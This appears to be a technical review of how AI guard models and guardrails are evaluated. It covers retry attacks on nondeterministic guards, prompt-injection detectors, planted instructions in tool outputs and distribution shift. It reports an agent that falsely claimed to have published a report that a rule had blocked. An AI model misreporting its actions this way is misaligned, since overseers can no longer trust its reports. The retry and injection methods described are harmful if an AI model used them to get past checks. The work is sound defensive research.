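Against a deterministic rule, a second try with the same refund achieves nothing, but a guard model's answer can change. If it blocks an improper refund with probability 0.95 on each independent try, the chance that the refund gets through at least once in 20 tries is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Customers who are refused ask again, and agents may retry on their own. A simulation that allows only one try per refund would show 5% getting through.

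The 64% figure holds only if every improper refund has the same 0.95 chance of being blocked on each try. If 0.95 is an average over refunds with different chances, the share let through is lower. For example, a guard that always blocks 95% of improper refunds and always passes the other 5% lets through 5%, whether people try once or 20 times. A guard that always blocks 90% and has a 50% chance of blocking each of the rest on each try has the same average, but after 20 tries it will have let through almost all of the remaining 10%. An average of 0.95 is therefore compatible with anything from 5% to 64% getting through after 20 tries.

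The second guard is closer to what studies have found. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev graded the same answers five times. About 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all on items it had scored within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better. About 30% of the questions got the same verdict every time, while a few split almost evenly. The paired answers were deliberately similar in quality, so these figures probably overstate how often a guard model would change its verdict on ordinary refunds.

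#### Why answers change at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring next token, which should remove the randomness, but some variation remains. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, reports that Horace He attributed most of this variation to changing server load. He's post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* in September 2025, disputed the usual explanation, which was rounding combined with the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor finishes its parallel work.

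*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how a model can give different replies to the same request. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then change too. The shop's guard model could block a borderline refund on a quiet night and pass the same refund at noon, when the server is busier.

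Most of these differences don't matter for safety. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), the text of 9.34% of outputs differed, with no measurable effect on safety scores. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batching changes a model's decision to refuse a harmful request. Automated scoring flagged apparent changes in 0.51% of the safety tests on three small models. A manual review confirmed only 17 of 63 apparent changes, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. In a larger comparison of 15 models, the rate ranged from 0.00% to 2.39%.

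Other studies report more variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusal decisions flipped 7.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. For prompts that a model answered at least once, the median number of tries needed to get an answer was two. When *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) resubmitted unchanged cases, Llama Guard 3 changed no verdicts on one task, while general language models acting as judges changed 4.0% to 8.6% of theirs. But in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged 100 contested moderation cases 1,000 times each at a temperature of 0.1 and never changed a decision.

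These numbers come from different models, tasks and scoring methods, so they can't be combined into a typical flip rate. But they show that a tester can't assume the rate is zero, and that it takes little work to measure. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) first measured the background variation by running each prompt three times, unchanged, at temperature zero. They then reworded the safety policy without changing its meaning, which flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that background.

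This check is needed even when the overall score is stable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a language model compared answers from two other models, and an identical rerun changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. The total score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because most of the changes cancelled out. Similarly, a guard model's detection rate could stay at 80% between runs even though it catches different refunds.

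Engineers can remove the variation due to batching if they control the server. When Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had changed before, 22 changed again on the standard software, and none did with a setting that keeps the calculation the same for every batch size. This setting slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version and 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version. With less slowdown, the shop could partly fix the problem by storing the first verdict for each order and reusing it when the same refund request comes back. That would stop identical retries from getting a new verdict, but not retries with a reworded reason.

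### Reporting a range

In the shop's simulation, two guards that each miss 10% of improper refunds, independently of each other, together let through 1%. With a million simulated refunds, the program might print this as 1.00% with a margin of error of 0.02 percentage points. That margin covers only the noise from the random number generator. It doesn't include any error in the assumed miss rates or in the assumption of independence, and simulating more refunds wouldn't reduce that error.

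Sensitivity analysis, which means rerunning the calculation with different assumptions, helps. The ranges of assumed values should come from measurements where possible. Llama Guard 3's miss rates in *What Can Be Enforced?* were 15% and 46%, and the correlations between Yang's judges were as high as 0.60. This table shows the joint miss rate for two guards across those values.

| Each guard misses | φ = 0 | φ = 0.3 | φ = 0.6 |
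|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 6.4% |
| 15% | 2.3% | 6.1% | 9.9% |
| 46% | 21.2% | 28.6% | 36.1% |

The original 1% is the best result in the table. Changing one assumption at a time would have given a worst case of 21.2%, so the assumptions should also be varied together. The ranges also need to be wide. A cautious-looking range of 0.80 to 1.00 around Dubey's assumed detection rate would have excluded the 0.548 that Dubey later measured. Measured rates are uncertain too. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, got attack success rates between 71% and 85% on one model just by varying reasonable details of the set-up.

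Working backwards from an acceptable joint miss rate is often more informative than the full table. If the shop can accept a joint miss rate of 3% and trusts the 10% miss rate for each guard, φ has to stay below about 0.22. All six pairs of judges in Yang's study exceeded that when escalations to a human counted as misses, so it makes sense for the shop to measure φ first.

Sometimes the range is so wide that the simulation can't answer the question. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model judge that caught only around 20% of the defects in a transaction agent's conversations. If such a judge flags 10% of conversations, the true share with defects could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the false positive rate and exact detection rate assumed for the judge. If it flags nothing, no correction can recover the true share.

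The shop should state its own result conditionally: if each guard misses 10% to 46% of improper refunds, the correlation between their misses is between 0 and 0.6, and each refund gets one try, the pair lets through 1% to 36% of improper refunds. Whatever these values are, the pair never misses more than the better guard would miss alone, as long as both guards judge the same refund and either can block it.

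## What happened in studies that tested both a stand-in and real models?

Rules enforced by fixed code mostly held when real models replaced scripts and templates. Figures that depended on what a model wrote, read or chose often changed, and one study counted its results in a way that could hide a change. This evidence comes from six papers published in 2026. They more often replace the agent, the author of the attack messages or the people who decide which answers are right, and rarely swap only a stand-in guard model for a real one. Dubey's study is still the most direct swap of a judge, and it measured a detection rate far below the assumed one.

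### Rules that fixed code enforces

In *Agent libOS*, Zhang (2026) tested a runtime, the software layer through which an agent reaches files, websites and other programs. The runtime checks each action against the agent's permissions. Zhang first ran 33 tasks with scripted plans, so no language model chose the actions. All 33 succeeded safely. All 119 actions that took effect were authorised, and the runtime refused no action it should have allowed.

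This test could detect unauthorised effects. When Zhang switched off the code that keeps one process out of another's stored data, 2 of 121 effects were unauthorised. With a simple wrapper around the tools instead of the full runtime, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorised.

Zhang then gave a real model a different set of tasks, which included maintaining a code repository and issuing a partial refund through a simulated customer website. The website contained a planted instruction that the agent had to ignore. All 12 runs were safe and completed the task. This is consistent with the scripted result, but 12 runs are too few to rule out rare failures. Even if the true failure rate were 22%, all 12 runs would be safe about one time in 20. Zhang says that the figures describe one model and provider configuration and are not population rates.

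*NOMOS* kept its compiled policy rules fixed and changed the agent from Gemma 4 26B to Llama 3.3 70B. Neither agent is a stand-in, but the swap shows whether the result depends on the agent. The table gives the share of calls that broke the policy in an airline test, counting only calls that changed something, such as a booking.

| Agent model | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
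| Llama 3.3 70B | 359 of 413 (86.9%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |

The gate cut violations sharply with both agents. The 7.1% violation rate with Llama doesn't show that the gate worked less well there, because only two calls were violations. The rate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 23%, even if we treat the calls as independent.

The rate isn't zero, even though the rules are fixed code, because the gate enforces its compiled rules while the test counts violations against a separate version of the policy. A language model extracts the rules from the policy text, and a rule can come out weaker than the original clause. *NOMOS* traces one successful attack in its travel tests to such a rule. A test can therefore prove that the code enforces "no change without a confirmation" as written in the rule, but the original policy may require more.

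### What agents do when the rules leave a choice

In the banking test, no payment reached the attacker's account with either agent. That result carried over because the code ruled such payments out. However, the agents sometimes responded to the attack by making an unwanted payment to a payee that the policy permits. This happened in 8 of 288 attack trials with Gemma (2.8%) and 11 of 140 with Llama (7.9%). Because this rate depended on the agent, a bank that had measured it only with Gemma would have expected about a third of Llama's rate.

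Recorded runs have a related weakness, because they can't show how an agent would react to a refusal. Before using its rules live, *NOMOS* replayed them over transcripts of agents that had worked without a gate, to find rules that would block useful work. During development, this exposed one rule that would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in successful runs. In the two customer-service domains used for the evaluation, the rules would have refused five of the six recorded calls to one tool (83.3%), the highest rate for any tool. Yet task success in the live runs rose or stayed about level. A live agent can respond to a refusal, for example by asking the customer to confirm, so the replay's refusal rates didn't predict how many tasks the agents would finish.

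Zhang also found failures that a script wouldn't produce, since a script takes the route its author wrote and then stops. A second live experiment compared two ways of showing tools to the model, with 15 runs each. All 30 runs reached the intended result, but only 26 counted as fully correct. In the other four, the model took the wrong route or didn't end its run properly.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison outside guardrails. It simulates a market in which AI companies compete on 13 benchmarks. In the heuristic mode, fixed rules determine every decision. In the other mode, language models plan for the companies, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules still control the consumers and the media.

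The researchers asked whether keeping benchmark questions private narrows the gap between a company's scores and its users' satisfaction. The gap narrowed on ten of the 13 benchmarks with language models and on nine with fixed rules, and it widened on the rest. The direction of change was the same in both modes for 12 benchmarks, and the changes on the remaining one were small.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Both modes calculate scores with the same code, and Dave and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't test it. In the heuristic mode, 93% to 96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities with different weights rather than from companies investing differently once the questions were private. The researchers didn't measure this share with language models, where it may be lower. The companies' decisions still matter, because their investments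 over the whole run determine the abilities that get scored. When the researchers applied the same calculation to the companies' starting abilities, it gave the wrong direction for three benchmarks.

The heuristic mode leaves out strategic reasoning. Its simulated companies can't see whether a benchmark is public or private, so they can't plan around it. The researchers use this mode for statistics, with 50 runs per condition. They use the language models, with ten runs per condition, mainly to examine why the actors make their decisions. In one small comparison on another question, market concentration moved in opposite directions in the two modes. There is no real market in which only the privacy of the benchmarks changed, so neither mode has been checked against one.

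### Detection rates on text that real models wrote

Metere reports a perfect score that appears to hold for real models. The tested software comes from Metere's own firm, Metere Consulting, which also has a proprietary version. After testing the software on 1,600 templates, Metere had ten language models write messages from the same briefs. The table shows the recall, or detection rate, for each category of attack.

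| Category | What the test used | Recall on templates | Recall on model-written messages | Models included | Share of each model's messages that counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate bypass | An attempt to override the agent's instructions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5 | 68% to 100% |
| Audit forgery | A log entry for an action that never happened | 1.000 | 1.000 | 6 | 10% to 100% |
| Silent failure | A message containing a secret, such as an access key | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4 | 38% to 82% |
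| Wrong target | Private contact details sent to the wrong channel | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5 | 99.5% to 100% |

The last two columns help in interpreting the recall figures. Models often refuse to write an attack and return harmless text, which the software should let through. Metere therefore counted only messages that looked like real attacks, and included a model only if it produced at least ten of them. Some of the ten models refused nearly everything or ran out of their free allowance, which left between four and six models per category.

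The audit forgery result belongs with the fixed-code results above. The test harness adds the false log entry itself, and the software compares the log with what happened. The wording of the message doesn't affect that comparison, so there was no reason for the score to change.

The results for gate bypass and wrong targets are better evidence about detection. With four small open-weight models, at least 99.5% of the messages counted, and the software blocked all of those. Its patterns therefore worked on text that didn't come from the templates. But the models wrote from the same briefs, which may have kept their messages close to what the patterns match.

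For messages with secrets, the method of counting is a problem. A message counts as an attack if the software blocks it, or if a second, broader list of patterns recognises it. A harmful message that neither one recognises disappears from the calculation. Let B be the number of blocked attacks, M the number that the software passed but the second list recognised, and U the number that neither recognised:

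reported recall = B / (B + M)

actual recall = B / (B + M + U)

M was zero, so the reported recall was 1.000 regardless of U. The shop would have the same problem if it counted a refund as fraud only when its own guardrail or a similar phrase list flagged it.

A follow-up test suggests that U wasn't zero. Metere widened the software's patterns and repeated the test with four models. The software blocked 295 of 400 messages, up from 257.5 (the half comes from averaging two channels). Recall was 1.000 both times. Metere calls the newly blocked messages coverage gaps, not missed catches, but a user whose access key had leaked would probably call them misses. The models also wrote new messages for the second run, so the wider patterns may not explain the whole increase.

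The software's recall in the first run was between 64%, if every message it let through contained a real secret, and 100%, if none did. The 64% is itself uncertain because the paper gives two different shares for one of the four models, 59.5% and 82.5%, and the total of 257.5 uses the higher one. The false positive rate is less ambiguous. The free version blocked none of the legitimate messages that models wrote for this category.

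*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested the PromptGuard scanner, a trained classifier from the open-source guardrail framework LlamaFirewall, on fixed texts and in live runs. On fixed texts, the scanner blocked all three blatant examples, one of five short attack texts and none of 19 larger bundles of test material. In live runs on simulated banking tasks, it checked 26 tool results, eight of which contained an attack, and let all 26 through. The 12 runs with the scanner matched the 12 without it, action for action.

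The static test would have predicted a detection rate of 100%, 20% or 0%, depending on which fixed texts the tester had chosen. This comparison shows that results on three obvious examples are weak evidence of live performance. It doesn't establish whether static tests are usually too optimistic, because the live texts differed from all the fixed ones.

The live test also revealed a problem with using all planted attacks as the denominator. Six of the 12 runs in each condition had a planted attack, but it reached the agent in only four. In the other two, the agent never called the tool that would have returned it. Counting those two runs as successful resistance would have overstated the number of attacks resisted.

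### When people replace the developers' answer key

A test can also use a stand-in for the correct answers. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tested a program that uses fixed rules to allow an agent's action, deny it or send it to a person for review. Another program supplied the correct answers for 60,000 synthetic cases. The rule-based program matched those answers in 98.88% of cases and never allowed an action that it should have denied or sent for review.

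The researchers then wrote 150 cases about public administration, IT and data protection under EU and Austrian law. Two people labelled the cases independently, without seeing any system's decisions, and agreed on all 150. The program's decisions matched their labels in 80.00% of cases. It again allowed nothing that it should have stopped, and in all 30 of its errors, it sent a harmless action for review.

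The second test changed both the cases and the labels, so the fall from 98.88% to 80.00% could have more than one cause. But the developers had written provisional labels for the 150 cases in the second test, and these matched the annotators' labels on 120. In the other 30, the developers had chosen "review" and the annotators chose "allow". The paper's discussion implies that these are the 30 cases the program got wrong. If so, the same decisions would have scored 100% against the developers' labels and 80% against the annotators'.

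The burden on users was greater than one would expect from an error rate of 20%. The annotators would have allowed 80 of the 150 actions, and the program held up 30 of those, or 37.5%. In the shop, that would mean sending more than a third of proper refunds to a colleague.

Two general-purpose policy engines, OPA and Cedar, ran equivalent rules and got the same score, with the same kind of error. The excessive caution therefore probably came from the policy, not the program that applied it. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, judged the same cases correctly 97.33% of the time, also without allowing anything improper. That was one model in one configuration, so Mohsenzadegan and colleagues don't claim that language models are safer or less safe than fixed rules.

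The program still made no improper approvals when scored against the human labels, but it could have made that mistake in only 70 cases, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Sending every case for review would also have produced no improper approvals.

### Missing scores and misleading logs

With a real model, a tester sometimes has to decide what to do with a run that has no usable result. In 80 runs by Singh and Srinivasa, some configurations used a guardrail that could pass suspicious actions to a language-model judge, which it did 18 times. The judge returned a readable verdict six times and failed the other 12, and the guardrail blocked the action after each failure. A log of blocked actions would include all 18, although the judge had given a verdict on only six.

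The researchers replayed the 18 inputs to find the cause. The same 12 failed because the model reached its 256-token limit before completing an answer. With a 2,048-token limit, the model returned a verdict for all 18. A stand-in that returns "block" immediately would never have reached the limit.

Singh and Srinivasa left the 12 affected runs unscored and calculated how much those runs could have changed the results. In one configuration, eight of the 12 planned attack runs had a score, and four of those eight were harmful. That is 50% of the scored runs, but the share for all 12 could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, depending on the four unscored runs. The scored runs also weren't a random sample, because a run could lose its score only if the guardrail had found something suspicious enough to ask the judge about.

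The researchers also measured harm independently of the guardrail's logs, by checking which data had reached the receiving server and which files had changed. They warn that a log can record a block even though the data arrived. The agent's own account can also be wrong. In four runs, a rule the researchers had written stopped the agent from publishing a report, but the agent claimed each time that it had published it.

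The studies' direct measurements also had gaps. In one series, the original detector found five disclosures of a test secret but missed three that a later check found. Another attack task caused no harm even without a guardrail, so the absence of harm with the guardrail was no evidence that it had prevented anything.

Artificial traffic can make a guardrail look worse as well as better. In Metere's largest template test, the full proprietary version wrongly flagged at least 8,472 of 10,000 legitimate messages in every category. That version includes a monitor that reacts to 60 or more requests a minute, and the test sent about 250 a second. Metere reports these figures separately and doesn't expect the same problem at normal speed, but the template test can't be used to estimate the false-flag rate at that speed.

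### How well the pattern holds

The comparisons suggest, with some exceptions, that fixed code tends to keep enforcing the same condition when the model changes, as long as it still receives the right inputs. In Noorain and colleagues' agent loop, it did not receive them. The comparisons also suggest that rates that depend on how a model reads text or what it chooses need to be measured again.

Fixed code doesn't guarantee a stable rate, however. The program that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested used no language model in its final decision, but its score still depended on who supplied the correct answers, so human judgement has to be measured again too. Some detection rates do carry over. Metere's results for gate bypass and wrong targets stayed almost perfect on messages from several real models, but Metere could establish this only by testing on those messages as well.

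The evidence is also limited. Zhang's main live result rests on 12 runs, the airline result for Llama on 28 calls, and Metere's result for secrets on four small models. The developers invented the 150 legal cases, and two people labeled them. In five of the six papers, the authors tested a system or simulation they had built. Singh and Srinivasa tested other people's software and their own rules, on tasks they had written or adapted. None of the six papers reports a replication by an outside team, and developers may be less likely to publish a comparison in which their system did badly.

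The enforcement findings are more credible than these sample sizes alone would make them, because the argument from all possible verdicts also supports them. Only the measurements support the detection and false positive rates.

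## Do real guard models keep their test scores on live traffic?

Guard models often don't keep their test scores on live traffic. Testing the real guard model instead of the stand-in measures the component that will ship, but the test data still differs from what customers and agents produce. Guard models' scores have dropped by anywhere from about one percentage point to more than 90 when the data changed, depending on the model and the data, although a few models kept their scores. Most of this evidence compares one test set with another. Only two of the studies below, one by researchers at IBM and one from Uber, used records of real use.

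### Test data from the same source as the training data

A developer who trains a guard model usually sets aside some of the examples for testing. The model hasn't seen those examples, but they share formatting, topics and style with the ones it learned from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this similarity raises test scores. Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained simple classifiers on the activations of four language models, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads text. One test used examples from the same datasets as the training data. For the other, Fomin trained the classifiers on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset in turn.

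The measure was AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 on ordinary splits and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. This 8.4-point gap means that the share of malicious-harmless pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

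The average hides large differences between datasets. The table gives the accuracy of the Llama-based classifier on four of them.

| Dataset | Tested on new items from a dataset used in training | Tested with the whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (half malicious) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| enron (harmless business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
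| safeguard (30% malicious) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

All the Enron emails are harmless, so every error there is a false positive. Based on the ordinary test, a company would have expected the classifier to flag fewer than 1 in 100 of its emails, but it flagged about 17 in 100 when they came from an unfamiliar source. The detection rate also depended on the language model. On InjecAgent, a held-out set of attacks hidden in tool responses, it was 98.9% with Llama and 0% with a small Qwen model.

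One likely explanation for the gap is that the classifier learns to recognise datasets. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to predict the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Removing 14 suspicious features hardly changed the AUC, and datasets that mix both kinds of prompt still showed an average gap of 12.5 points. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

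Released guard models may also have been trained on the public test sets. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a model called ProtectAI v2 had a perfect F1 score (which combines precision and the detection rate) on a benchmark that overlaps public data, but scored zero on 200 unseen prompts. It treats this as evidence of memorisation. However, the unseen set tests for harmful requests, while ProtectAI v2 was built to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. This mismatch could also explain the zero score, as Fomin too measured a detection rate of 0% for this model on harmful requests.

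In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B was 57.2 points less accurate on 145 newly written prompts than on 1,300 public ones, but the cause is similarly ambiguous. The new prompts hid their purpose behind a professional context, whereas the public ones were openly harmful, so the gap reflects the harder task as well as any memorisation of the public prompts. The cause matters little to a team choosing a guard model, because the public score poorly predicted accuracy on the new prompts.

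### The format of a tool's output

Many guard models are trained on prompts that people typed, but a guardrail for agents also has to read tool outputs, such as calendar entries, bank records and order histories. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen released prompt-injection detectors on tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls without a language model or any attack, so every output was known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the same calls, and labelled every output that had changed as injected.

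On the harmless outputs, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 93.1%. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its top score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. It flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's outputs. Because one flag stops a task, this would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

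Part of the problem was the format. AgentDojo returns records with a field name before each value. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate stayed between 73% and 75%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a tag for the source of a text. Changing the tag from "other" to the one for tool results cut its false positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. If the shop's developers changed how they write a refund record into the guard model's prompt, they could change its false positive rate this much, even though the refunds stayed the same. A stand-in that reads the card field directly would give the same verdicts before and after.

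Format also affects detection. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. BIPIA hides attacks in emails, tables and code answers, and PIGuard's training data included 1,116 of its inputs. The 95.1% excludes the attacks that Liu found in that training data, and including them would have raised it only to 97.9%. PIGuard had learned what BIPIA's inputs look like, which made new attacks in the same kinds of text easy to detect.

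The reverse comparison supports this. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of the cases with one of the other nine. The small difference means little with only nine attacks in the second group, but having trained on an attack clearly gave no large advantage. So checking only whether the exact test sentences appear in the training data will miss a lot of what inflates a score.

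The detectors' ranking by false positive rate was more consistent across the two agent benchmarks than their ranking by detection rate. The rank correlations were 0.67 and 0.28, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Someone else's test on agent data can therefore help rule out a detector that flags too much harmless content, but it is less useful for predicting which detector will catch the most attacks. Both benchmarks use tidy, synthetic records, and Liu expects the absolute rates to differ on real web pages and long documents.

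### A self-harm detector that learned from Reddit

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, built a guard model that flags text about self-harm. They built it from 40,000 Reddit posts, some from a forum about suicide and the rest from a general forum for teenagers, and then ran it on 20,000 labelled entries from a company's internal language-model logs. The last two columns of the table show the versions they retrained afterwards.

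| | Original, Reddit posts | Original, logs | Retrained with three labels, logs | Retrained with two labels, logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 96.0% | 36.0% | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 30.2% | 82.2% | 75.2% |

The table suggests that precision collapsed on the logs mainly because self-harm is rare there. The percentages imply that only 89 of the 20,000 entries concerned it, compared with about half of the Reddit test posts. If the detector had kept both of its Reddit error rates, its precision on the logs would have been about 20%, lower than the measured 30%. Its false positive rate fell on the logs, but it became worse at detecting self-harm and found only 32 of the 89 entries. Zhang and Ren instead say that false refusals make guardrails of this kind almost unusable in real use.

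They suspected two causes, machine-written text and a much wider range of topics. To test the first, they had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. The detection rate fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false positive rate barely changed. They used an automatic similarity score to check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, and more than 98% of the pairs scored above 0.8. That check is rather weak. One of their example paraphrases scores 0.91 but leaves out several sentences, including one in which the writer mentions feeling alone. Some of the drop in detection may therefore be due to lost content.

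To address the second cause, they collected the detector's false positives from the logs, had people confirm them, and added them to the training data under a third label, "neutral". In another experiment, they dropped the harmless Reddit posts and used the false positives as the only harmless examples. Both versions of the detector did far better on the logs and about as well as before on Reddit.

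The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The new training examples came from the same logs as the test entries, which is the situation Fomin warns about, and the paper doesn't report keeping the two apart. It is also odd that detection rose from 32 to 83 of the 89 entries when the only machine-written examples added were harmless ones, and the paper doesn't explain why. The test also kept only entries that all five annotators had labelled the same way, so it left out the ambiguous messages that live traffic includes.

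### The same request in another language

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested one way live traffic can differ from test data, the language of the user's request. They took 1,220 labelled agent steps from AgentDojo runs and translated only the request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The agent's proposed action, its history and the correct label stayed the same, so any changed verdict had to come from the language or from random variation. To measure the random variation, they also ran a version that changed only the spacing.

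Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, French changed 1.5% more verdicts than the spacing did, and Amharic changed 4.4% more. Mid-sized models tended to block more harmless steps. Only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters had significant losses in detection, the largest being 7.4 points for Nemotron Nano 9B in Amharic. The most sensitive group was four guards whose developers had trained them specifically to judge agents.

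These averages are small because most requests were unaffected. For one request, for a highly rated hotel in Paris, a guard called TS-Guard blocked 12% of the agent's steps in English and 92% in Turkish. A developer would notice in the first Turkish test that an English phrase list misses every Turkish phrase, but if a guard model works for most Turkish requests, its failures are harder to notice.

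### A guard that gave the same verdicts without the request

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate guard in the study, and translation changed none of its verdicts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran all 1,220 steps three times with the user's request removed from the prompt, and all 3,660 verdicts matched the ones it gave with the request included.

They conclude that this guard doesn't use the request. It may not have needed to, because the agent's history contained enough information. In about 60% of the steps, the history repeated most of the request's main words. The benchmark therefore can't show how well the guard would use a request when the verdict depends on it. For example, if a customer asks for a replacement kettle and the agent proposes a refund, the refund record could look normal, and only the customer's message would show the mistake.

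A hand-written stand-in couldn't have revealed this, because its author decides which inputs it uses. Removing the customer's message would only confirm what the author had already written, whether that was a phrase list that checks only the reason for the refund or a rule that compares the refund with the message. Nobody specifies which inputs a trained model relies on, so the only way to find out is to remove one and see whether the verdicts change.

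The finding also shows that testing with the finished prompt, as advised, can miss a fault in the prompt template. If the template had dropped the user's request, this guard's score would not have changed and the test would have passed.

### Thresholds set on a different mix

A guard model may rank most refunds correctly on new traffic but still perform badly, because the developer chose its threshold for the old traffic. Liu set each detector's 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the test, and points out that this favours the detectors. A shop, however, has to choose its threshold before it sees the refunds.

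The code that converts a model's labels into verdicts can have the same effect as a threshold. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guard models on 79,331 prompts, including Qwen Guard, which answers "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Counting "controversial" as unsafe raised Qwen Guard's detection rate from 46.8% to 84.0% and moved it from tenth place to first. The published precision figures imply that its false positive rate also rose, from about 7% to 46%. All the harmless prompts came from one dataset, with labels based on an automatic toxicity score, so a shop couldn't use either rate to predict its own false positive rate.

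Even with the more sensitive setting, Qwen Guard's detection rate depended on the dataset. It caught all 103 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a dataset of adversarial requests, but only 84 of 154 from StrongREJECT, another such dataset. The next four models in the ranking caught at least 99% of the prompts from each.

Recalculating a threshold can restore precision but leave many cases undecided. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies classifiers that decide a case only when their confidence is high enough. When the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, precision under the old settings fell to 75.3%. Adjusting the settings to the exact new mix of requests restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then decided only 45.5% of cases.

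That adjustment works only if the right answer for each kind of request stays the same. If the shop shortened its returns period, the requests might look the same while some correct verdicts changed, and only newly labelled examples would show the change. In the study, when the correct verdict changed for 5% of cases, fresh labels brought precision back to 91.3%, but the system decided only about half as many cases. At 10%, it stopped deciding any. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

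### What production requests look like

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. It checks each request before it reaches the agent and each reply before it reaches the customer. A request can contain ordinary language, structured data or both, and the app may attach session details. About 2.1% of production prompts exceed the length limit, and the system rejects them before they reach the guard model, so a detection rate calculated from the model's verdicts would exclude them.

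Many unwanted requests aren't attacks. For example, a customer might ask a ride-booking assistant for medical advice. On a benchmark by Pal and colleagues, a general language-model judge with a short description of the agent caught 92.6% of attacks but only 57.3% of these out-of-scope requests. A guardrail with a list of what the agent is allowed to do, revised once after a review of the guardrail's mistakes, caught 93.5% of the out-of-scope requests.

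Other messages combine a valid request with an unwanted one. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of these. Its false positive rate on the benchmark was 3.6% if blocking them counts as correct, and 17.1% if it counts as an error. The shop, not the guard model, would have to decide whether to block a message that asks for both a proper refund and an improper one.

How often each request occurs matters too. Uber considered one small model that approved 67% of a random sample of legitimate requests but only 49% of the most frequent ones. A test set that includes each type of request once would give the common ones too little weight.

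Uber's guardrail is also the clearest case of a guard model whose scores didn't fall in production. On the benchmark, it wrongly approved 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate ones. Pal and colleagues report production rates of less than 2% and less than 1%, respectively. The benchmark was deliberately hard, with fluent requests that would have been valid for a different agent. The developers also ran the guardrail on live traffic before it could block anything, and used what they saw to extend the list of allowed requests.

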